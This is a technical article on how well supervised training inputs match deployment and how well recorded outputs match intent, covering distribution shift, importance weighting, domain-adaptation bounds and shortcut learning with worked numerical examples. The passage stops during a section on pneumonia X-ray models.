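# Coverage and quality in supervised training data: do the inputs match deployment, and do the outputs match intent?

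## Training pairs: the inputs a model sees and the outputs it is told to give

Supervised learning is the usual way to build a predictor from examples. Each example is a training pair, made up of an input and the output the model should learn to give for it. A photograph might be paired with the word "cat", or a loan application with the fact that the applicant later repaid. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the model's outputs on those inputs are close to the recorded ones. The builders then use the model on inputs that have no recorded answer.

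A loss function puts a number on "close". It takes the model's output and the recorded output and returns a penalty, in the simplest case 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, call the average penalty over the training pairs the empirical risk, and training is a search for parameters that make it small. (The 0-or-1 penalty is very hard to minimise directly, so programs minimise a smoother stand-in.)

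A low average loss on the training pairs proves little, since a flexible enough model can memorise them. Builders therefore score the model on a held-out test set, made up of pairs kept out of training. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, the average loss on this set is an unbiased estimate of the loss on future examples if the test items come from the same distribution as the future ones. The lecturer adds that this condition is "usually wrong, because the world will change".

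That condition mostly concerns inputs. A second condition, which gets less attention, is that the recorded outputs must be the ones the builders wanted. Training data can fail to meet either condition, and the two failures need different fixes.

### Labels, demonstrations and chat responses

Systems very different from image classifiers also learn from input-output pairs. In behaviour cloning, an expert performs a task, and the recording pairs each observation available to the robot with the action the expert took. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats these pairs as ordinary supervised data and assumes that the expert acted optimally. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the method is attractive because demonstrations capture behaviour that is hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

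A chat model takes at least two stages to build. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result writes fluently, but nothing has yet settled how it should behave when somebody asks it a question. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, continues the training on prompts paired with desired responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for one pair as

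$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the recorded response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$, and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token. The sum runs over the response only, so the model is not trained to predict the prompt. A response of 200 tokens amounts to 200 classification problems, each with the prompt and the response so far as its input and the next token as its label. According to No Starch Press' textbook chapter *Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a loss of 2.3 means that the model gives the recorded token a probability of about 0.10, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165.

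The three cases differ in who supplies the output. Annotators label images, and a demonstrator moves the robot's arm. For language models, the supplier is now often a teacher model, another model whose responses serve as the training outputs. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred language model, describes 1.38 million question-and-answer pairs on the countries of the Arab League built this way. One model wrote the questions and answered them. That model and a second one fact-checked every answer, and the pairs that both flagged were discarded.

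A chat response also differs from a class label because many versions of it can be acceptable. A response "agrees" with the intended output if it is one the builders would accept, which is harder to score than whether two labels match. The argument below does not depend on how agreement is scored.

### Two substitutions

Write $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ for the frequencies with which inputs occur in the training source, and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ for their frequencies once the model is in use, the deployment distribution. Write $y$ for the recorded output, and $y^*$ for the intended output: what the people building the system would want for that input, whether or not the dataset records it. With $f$ for the model and $\ell$ for the loss, the error that matters is

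$$R^*_{\text{dep}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{dep}}}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y^*)\big]$$

that is, the average disagreement with intent over the inputs the model will meet. Training works on something else. It minimises an average over the $n$ pairs in hand, which for large $n$ approximates

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

Two symbols have changed. The training frequencies stand in for the deployment frequencies, and the recorded output stands in for the intended one.

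Each substitution corresponds to a property of the dataset. *Input coverage* is how well the training inputs represent those the model will meet in use, including rare ones. *Output fidelity* is how closely the recorded outputs agree with the intended ones. A dataset can be high in one and low in the other, as an example in the No Starch chapter shows, though the chapter uses it for a different purpose. A company wants a model to answer customers, and it has 10,000 old email exchanges and 1,000 new examples that its best agents wrote to the current style guide. The old emails contain real customer questions, but the answers vary in quality and are sometimes outdated. The new examples have the right answers, but the agents made up the questions. The author expects the new examples to produce the better model, because SFT data is meant to shape behaviour and need not be a representative sample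 of reality. This is a practitioner's judgement, presented without an experiment. It also leaves out the obvious third option of having the best agents answer a selection of the real emails.

Where supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives no guidance, a model falls back on its pretraining prior, which is what it learned from general text. Builders choose their data mixtures with this in mind. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), most of the SFT tokens come from records of agents working on code. About 22% come from non-agentic material, which the team included to keep the model from forgetting how to do other things. The team did not choose that share by counting users' requests. Coverage in SFT therefore depends on whether the data determines the behaviour that users' inputs call for, and matching the frequency of those inputs is only one way to achieve this.

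Standard theory deals with neither substitution. Hardt and Recht split the risk into the empirical risk and the generalization gap, which measures how much worse a model does on fresh examples from the same distribution. Most of the mathematics of learning is about bounding that gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same-distribution assumption as a contract that deployment often breaks, and adds a term for the difference in risk between the training and deployment distributions. This term is not guaranteed to be small without assuming some relation between the two distributions. The difference between $y$ and $y^*$ usually has no term. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, define the loss against "the true output value", as most authors do, but in a real dataset that value is the output someone recorded.

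### A worked example

Take a classifier that meets two groups of inputs. Group A makes up 95% of the training inputs and group B 5%. In use the shares are 60% and 40%. The trained model errs on 2% of A and on 20% of B, much as one would expect for a group with so few training pairs. The held-out test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it has the same 95-to-5 mix:

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

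In deployment the same model, with the same error on each group, gives

$$0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$$

So far every label has been right. Now let a tenth of group A carry a consistent wrong label, perhaps because the annotators' instructions misdescribed one type of input. This is a systematic label error: it recurs for the same kind of input, so the model can learn it as a rule. (A random label error occurs by chance, and such errors on similar inputs tend to cancel.) Suppose that the model learns it. On that tenth of A it now gives the recorded answer, and the recorded answer is wrong. If its other mistakes on A, the original 2%, all fall outside the mislabelled tenth, its error on A against intent is 12%, and in deployment

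$$0.60 \times 12\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 15.2\%$$

Any overlap would lower the total, because with only two possible labels, a model that fails to reproduce a wrong label gives the right answer. Complete overlap would bring the total down to 12.8%.

The test still reads 2.9%. A tenth of its group A items carry the same wrong label, the model gives that label, and the scoring program marks it correct. The four combinations look like this:

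| Error of the same model | Scored against recorded outputs | Scored against intended outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training mix of inputs (95/5) | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| Deployment mix of inputs (60/40) | 9.2% | 15.2% |

An ordinary held-out test measures performance in the top left cell, but users get the performance in the bottom right one. The effect of each fault also depends on the other. Wrong labels lower the score by 9.5 points on the training mix but only 6.0 on the deployment mix, because the mislabelled inputs belong to the group that becomes less common in use. The share of the shortfall attributed to each fault therefore depends on which one a team corrects first.

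A bigger test set from the same source would only estimate the 2.9% error rate more precisely. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same data into different training and test parts, has the same limitation. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (2019), an Australian defence science report, states the general point in its title. Breaking the score down by group helps a little. In a test of 1,000 items, about 50 would come from group B, enough to show that the model does badly there (a 20% error rate, with a standard error of nearly 6 points) if someone checks. But the 40% figure describes deployment and can't be found from the dataset. The breakdown doesn't reveal the label fault either, because the test labels contain the same error.

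Both faults occur in practice. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that some of the textbook's authors advised. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Samples from patients were easy to get but samples from healthy older men were not, so the company asked university students to donate blood as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. Any held-out portion of the samples would have had the same differences, so the classifier would have scored well on it too. The advisers explained this to the company and said that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the fault.

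On the output side, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. Models pick up such errors, and higher-capacity models reproduced the pattern of errors more than smaller ones did, according to VentureBeat's news report on the study, *MIT study finds systematic labeling errors in popular AI benchmark datasets*. The Jais 3 team had the same problem with machine-generated data. When two models fact-check from memory, they miss any error they both share with the writer, so for the most error-prone topics the team used an outside source, a fixed copy of Arabic Wikipedia.

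### Kinds of distribution shift

Researchers classify mismatches between training and deployment by which part of the data distribution changes. The classification matters here because only some kinds of mismatch can show up in unlabelled inputs.

Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change ($p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{dep}}(x)$) but the right output for each input stays the same ($p(y \mid x)$ is fixed). Kimura and Hino trace the formulation to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The first half of the worked example is a special case that *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their weights change, here from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40. The textbook's cat-and-dog classifier, which is trained on photographs and then given cartoons, is a harsher case. The cartoons lie outside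 the support of the training data, which is the set of inputs with any chance of appearing in it. Counting rare examples more heavily can help with group B, which was rare but present in training, but it can't help with the cartoons because the training data has no cartoons to count.

*Label shift*, also known as target shift, is a change in how common each output is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for a given output, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common while its symptoms stay the same. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* says that a chat model will probably refuse too often if 60% of its training responses decline to answer but only 5% should in use. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports a real case in CLINC, a dataset of user requests, where requests outside the system's scope make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official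 test set. In the paper's experiments, reweighting could correct such a shift, but the corrected system answered fewer requests.

*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for a given input, so that $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, diagnostic criteria get revised, and the word for a soft drink varies across the United States. Concept shift damages output fidelity because the recorded outputs were right when someone wrote them but no longer match what the builders want. Inputs alone cannot reveal it. In the textbook's extreme case, every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the pictures stay the same. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on failure detection for models of tabular data, therefore lists concept shift as undetectable without labels from deployment. Even some fresh labels may not be enough to catch it quickly. In the *Available Guardrails* experiments,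 monitoring over 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% concept shift.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that covariate shift, a change in the inputs, is more common in computer vision, where people label a given picture consistently. It argues that changes in the right answer for a given input are more common in tabular data, where the columns leave out variables that matter. For example, if a loan table has no column for local unemployment, applicants with identical entries can repay at different rates in different years.

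A shift between training and deployment data doesn't always hurt a model's performance. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, measures how much a model's score drops on shifted data compared with data like its training set. The team chose datasets with large drops and left out others whose real shifts had caused no large drop, so the results show how large the drop can be but are weak evidence of its typical size.

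Input coverage can also be poor without covariate shift, so the two need separate definitions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes systems whose deployment inputs follow the training distribution exactly, but that distribution has a long tail of individually rare situations. A finite dataset will contain few or no examples of most of them. The model then fails on a sizeable share of deployment inputs, even though a statistical test correctly detects no shift.

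## When deployment inputs are rare or missing in training

In the two-group example, group B supplied 5% of the training inputs but 40% of the inputs in deployment. The standard fix for this kind of mismatch is importance weighting, which keeps the dataset as it is and changes how much each example counts. Shimodaira proposed it in the 2000 paper that formulated covariate shift.

### Counting rare examples more heavily

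Each training example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so an input that is four times as common in use as in training counts four times. The training program multiplies each example's loss by its weight before averaging. For any fixed model $f$, the expected value of that average is

$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y) \;=\; \sum_x p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

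The training frequencies cancel, leaving the average loss in deployment. The weighted average is therefore an unbiased estimate of that loss, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws of the dataset, although a single draw can be well off. The derivation assumes that the right output for each input is the same in training and deployment, and that $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is above zero wherever $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ is. The $y$ in the formula is still the recorded output, so weighting does not correct wrong labels.

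In the example, group A gets the weight 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and group B gets 0.40/0.05, or 8. Applied to the held-out test set, these weights give

$$0.95 \times 0.63 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 8 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$$

The unweighted test estimated this deployment figure at 2.9%. Cross-validation can use the same weights. Kimura and Hino show that weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased in theory, but they cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently too low.

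### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few examples now carry much of the total. A common rule of thumb expresses the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

Here the average squared weight is $0.95 \times 0.63^2 + 0.05 \times 8^2 \approx 3.58$, so the 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 2,800. Almost all of this reduction comes from group B, whose 500 examples account for 40% of the total weight.

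The rule assumes that the losses are unrelated to the weights, which makes it too optimistic here because the errors are concentrated in the group with the large weights. On a weighted test of 1,000 items, the 9.2% estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 0.9 for a fresh sample of 1,000 deployment inputs. The weighted items therefore measure this model's error about as precisely as 130 fresh ones would, not the 280 that the rule predicts.

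Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how the weights limit what a finite sample can establish. The average weight is always 1, and the variance of the weights is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1$. If no weight exceeds $M$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a fixed model satisfies

$$R_{\text{dep}} \le \hat{R}_w + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

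where $R_{\text{dep}}$ is the deployment error and $\hat{R}_w$ the weighted average on the sample. The square root contains $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$, which is one over the effective sample size. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance comes to 4.8 percentage points in the two-group example. It would be 2.5 without any shift.

The weights in the two-group case can't exceed 8, but with continuous inputs they can grow without limit. Suppose that training and deployment inputs both follow a bell curve around the same centre, but the deployment curve is ten times as wide. The training sample then holds very few points far from the centre. Cortes and colleagues calculate that the weight of the most extreme point grows roughly as $n^{0.99}$, almost as fast as the sample size $n$, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't dilute it. For bell curves in general, the weights have a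 finite variance only if the training spread is more than about 71% of the deployment spread. In a simulation, learning succeeded when the training spread was 0.75 times the deployment spread, but at 0.3 times the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples.

But unbounded weights do not always cause serious problems. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, Shalizi (2012) considers two bell curves of equal width whose centres differ by a twentieth of a standard deviation. The ratio between them has no upper limit, but it gets large only where both curves have almost no mass. The average squared weight (the second moment) is about 1.0025, so weighting 10,000 examples loses the equivalent of about 25. The second moment is therefore a better warning sign than the largest possible weight.

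Practitioners often accept some bias in return for stability. One method, also Shimodaira's, raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, group B's weight falls from 8 to 2.8 and the effective sample size recovers to about 8,000, but B now makes up only 16% of the weighted data, compared with 40% in deployment. Another method divides the deployment density by a blend of the training and deployment densities, $p_{\text{dep}}/((1-\lambda)p_{\text{train}}+\lambda p_{\text{dep}})$, which caps every weight at $1/\lambda$. On one small dataset in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023), the error was 55% with full weights and 29% with blended ones. The best power depends on the severity of the shift, the tails of the density ratio, the accuracy of the ratio's estimate, the noise and how wrong the model class is, according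 to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), and a team rarely knows any of these beforehand.

### Estimating the weights

So far the two densities have been given. In practice a team has its training inputs and, with luck, a pile of unlabelled inputs from deployment. A classifier can turn these into weights. The team marks each training input 0 and each deployment input 1, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If $c(x)$ is the resulting probability that $x$ came from deployment, Bayes' rule gives

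$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{dep}}}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

With 10,000 inputs from each side, group B contributes 500 from training and 4,000 from deployment. A good classifier gives a group B input a probability of 4,000/4,500 of coming from deployment. The odds are therefore 8 to 1, and 8 is the right weight. Classifying inputs correctly is not enough. The probabilities also have to be accurate, because a change in $c(x)$ from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

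Kimura and Hino survey methods that fit the ratio directly, without a classifier. Kernel mean matching, one of the best known, finds weights that make the average training input equal the average deployment input in a very rich feature space. If the team knows how examples got into the dataset, it can calculate the weight as the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for inputs like $x$. A bank that approves half of all applicants, but only a tenth of those with a certain profile, would give each approved applicant with that profile a weight of 5.

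All the estimators do badly when the two distributions are far apart, which is when a team most needs them. Shalizi considers the task as hard as estimating a probability density, which is difficult when inputs have many dimensions. The theory is still incomplete. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) studies how accurate an estimated ratio must be to replace the true one, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier work assumed the ratio was bounded or known exactly.

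Exact weights would not remove the noise either, as Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) point out in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*. To estimate an average outcome in deployment, they fit a regression to the training data, average its predictions over the deployment inputs, and add the weighted average of its mistakes on the training data. The large weights now multiply these mistakes, which are usually smaller than the outcomes.

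### Inputs that training never contained

If the bank never approves applicants with a certain profile, their chance of selection is zero and the formula is undefined for them. The weighted average can still be computed, but it converges to the deployment loss summed over covered inputs only, so every missing input counts as zero loss.

Suppose a new group C makes up 10% of deployment and never occurs in training, while A and B make up 54% and 36%, in the same ratio as before. The weighted test gives an error rate of 8.3%. If the model fails on half of group C, the true rate is 13.3%. The true weights would reveal the problem because they would average 0.9 instead of 1. But kernel mean matching is normally run with a constraint that keeps the average close to 1, which hides this sign.

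Segovia-Martín and colleagues propose a method that also puts weights on the deployment inputs. It caps the training weights at a constant $C$ and makes less confident predictions where the cap takes effect. Where there is no training data, the classifier gives every label equal probability. On five topic-classification tasks built from newsgroup posts, with training and test posts from different periods, its error rates were 11% to 22%, compared with 34% to 43% for the earlier methods. Low confidence on an unfamiliar input is useful only if someone can then deal with the case.

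Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, had this problem when clinics began using it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports on its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system grades photographs of the back of the eye and rejects those of poor quality. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of the clinics' 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in poor lighting, and some came out blurred or dark. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

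Declining a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure computed only on gradable images leaves out a fifth of the images the clinics produced, and those ungradable images burdened patients and nurses. The remedies were better lighting, a way to refer the hard cases, or training images taken in similar clinics. Reweighting a collection of clear photographs would not have helped.

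### When weighting is unnecessary

Weighting can improve the trained model when the model class does not contain the true relation between inputs and outputs. Suppose the true relation is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines. Any line will be wrong for some inputs, and the weights determine which ones. Without weights, training picks the line that fits best where the training data is dense, which may fit poorly on deployment inputs. If the true relation is itself a straight line, the same line is best for all inputs, so weighting gains nothing and adds noise.

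Shimodaira established this for models with a fixed number of parameters and very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger version for finite samples. When the model class contains the truth, and under some regularity conditions, no method beats ordinary unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess error shrinks in proportion to

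$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_{\text{dep}}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{train}}^{-1})}{n}$$

where the two $\mathcal{I}$ matrices, the Fisher information, measure how much inputs from each distribution reveal about the parameters. The result needs no limit on the weights, and even inputs outside the support need not be fatal. Take a line through the origin, fitted on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and used on inputs between 2 and 3. The ranges don't overlap at all, but the formula gives an excess error only 19 times what it would be on the training range, and more data reduces it.

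But data between 0 and 1 can't show whether the line stays straight beyond 1. Other rules may fit the training examples equally well, including rules that rely on shortcut features, which are cues that predict the output only in the training data.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can represent almost anything, so the favourable case is close to the usual one. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the kernel. With more data, the fitted function approaches the best approximation in its class, and if the true function lies outside the class, the weights determine which approximation that is. Even a flexible class can miss the truth, for example if it contains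 only smooth functions and the true function has a jump, though Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity narrows the gap. Another reason for caution is that Ge and colleagues' proof assumes a training loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have.

### Large networks that fit every example

Weighting can also fail, even without noise, because its effect can fade over long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect on predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had disappeared for most of the ratios. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed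 only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is somewhat inflated because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote of nine networks. The results of a replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), were consistent with these findings.

The usual loss for classifiers explains much of this. On an example that the model already gets right by a margin $z$, the loss is roughly $e^{-z}$. Multiplying that loss by $w$ is the same as reducing the margin by $\log w$, so a weight of 256 reduces it by only about 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its margins, and this constant reduction matters less and less as they grow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) supplied the formal theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For linear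 classifiers, training approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that a weight of 3 amounts to entering the same point three times. Copies of a point don't change the gap, so weights can't move the boundary.

Wang and colleagues conclude that weights lose their influence because of the exponential shape of the loss, not the size of the network. They replaced it with a loss that falls off as a power of the margin, so weights keep their influence however large the margins grow. On image datasets, the weighted version of their loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. Their theory also favours much larger weights than the textbook ones. In the setting they analysed, a ten-to-one imbalance calls for a weight of around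 1,000 on the rare class.

A simpler option is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it partly restored the effect of importance weighting, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. This fits the explanation, since only the L2 penalty stops the margins from growing. But the strength of the penalty then controls how much the importance weights matter, and there is no obvious reason to choose it for that purpose.

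Stopping training early is another option. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss re-weighting, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With re-weighting, it improved on all four together and had learned them by about step 70. In their mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without re-weighting, so re-weighting changes only the order of learning.

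This matters for fine-tuning because fine-tuning runs are short. Byrd and Lipton also applied weights when fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. The predictions of the more heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights probably do affect a run that short, though how much depends on when it stops. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) examines another setting in which weights still have an effect, retraining only the last layer of a network on more examples than that layer has parameters.

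Removing examples from the common group works where weighting fails, because it changes which points the network has to fit. Byrd and Lipton found that it clearly affected predictions, and they suggest it for large datasets. In the two-group example, cutting group A from 9,500 examples to 750 matches the deployment mix but leaves only 1,250 examples in total. That is less than half the effective sample size of 2,800 that weighting gives in theory.

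### A bound on error in a new domain

Everything above assumes that the right outputs stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop that assumption and ask how bad the error in a new domain can get. For a class $H$ of two-way classifiers, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

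Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in each domain. (With finite samples there is a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.) The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two classifiers disagree on training inputs and on deployment inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in $H$. The last term is

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h') + \varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h')\big]$$

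the combined error of the single classifier that does best on both domains together.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. The deployment error of $h$ is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree in deployment. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in training by at most half the divergence. They can disagree in training only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

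A team can estimate the divergence without any deployment labels by training a classifier to separate the two sets of inputs, much as it would to estimate weights. But estimating $\lambda$, the lowest combined error a single model can reach on the two domains, requires the right outputs in deployment. In the textbook's case of cats and dogs that swap labels overnight, the divergence would be zero and $\lambda$ would be 1, since any classifier that is right before the change is wrong after it. Anyone who uses the bound to argue that a model will transfer is therefore assuming that $\lambda$ is small, usually based on knowledge of the task.

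The bound is also loose. In the two-group example with correct labels, group B's share rises by 35 points, so a class that can single out B gives a bound of 2.9% + 35% + $\lambda$, while the actual error is 9.2%. A richer class makes $\lambda$ smaller but the divergence larger, and once some pair of classifiers in $H$ separates every training input from every deployment input, the bound allows an error of 100%.

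A few labelled examples from deployment help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training to minimise a weighted average of the two errors, $\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{dep}} + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$, for a team with many old examples and a few from deployment. The best $\alpha$ depends on the divergence and the two sample sizes. In their experiments on review sentiment, intermediate values of $\alpha$ did better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

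### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on web data exposes a model to far more kinds of input than any fine-tuning set contains. Evidence from image models suggests that pretraining helps with inputs missing from the fine-tuning set largely because of this wider coverage. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, became known for handling sketches and cartoons as well as photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) filtered a large web collection into one set of only natural images and another of only renditions, such as drawings, and trained CLIP models on them. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance on each style depended on having examples of that style in its training data.

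On that evidence, a web-trained model would make fewer mistakes on the cartoons that the cat-and-dog classifier got wrong, mainly because the web contains many cartoons. It contains far fewer dim retinal photographs from Thai clinics. A team that relies on pretraining to fill a gap in its own dataset needs some reason to think that the pretraining data included the missing inputs, whether those are medical images or user requests to a chat model.

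## When several rules fit the same training examples

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every output in its training data is right. This happens when the intended rule and an easier one give the same outputs for all the training inputs. If all the gulls in a set of training photographs are over the sea and all the pigeons are in streets, a model can fit the labels by learning to recognise gulls or by learning to recognise water.

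Suppose two rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the same output on every input in the support of the training data. They then have the same loss on the training pairs and on any held-out test set from the same source. In deployment, with the 0-or-1 loss, their error rates can differ by as much as the share of inputs on which they disagree:

$$\big|R^*_{\text{dep}}(f_1)-R^*_{\text{dep}}(f_2)\big| \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim p_{\text{dep}}}\big[f_1(x)\neq f_2(x)\big]$$

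When several rules fit the same training examples, the examples don't determine which one the model learns. Training tends to produce a rule that is easy for that kind of model to learn. In a pretrained model, the prior from pretraining also affects which rule it learns. Researchers call it shortcut learning when the model learns an easy rule that is wrong. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) surveys the topic.

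### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either forest or open water. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on repairing shortcuts, lists the counts:

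| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average weights each group by its size in training, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a 40% error rate on them would lower the average by less than half a point.

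The background rule doesn't fit this dataset perfectly, because 240 images contradict it, but a large network can use the background for most images and memorise the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that making a network bigger can raise its average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on the minority groups. They attribute this to a bias towards solutions that require less memorising.

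Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied how often the background matched the bird in the training images. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when half the backgrounds matched, 73.8% at the usual 95%, and 38.4% when all of them matched. On test images with a plain grey background, all three networks scored about 94%. So all three had learned what waterbirds look like, even the one trained on images where the background alone would have fitted every label. In ordinary images, though, the background outweighed the bird. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may have helped the networks learn the birds' appearance.

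Waterbirds has some label errors, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version with corrected labels. But label errors can't explain the pattern, since changing only the backgrounds moved worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Ordinary data collection can produce the same problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

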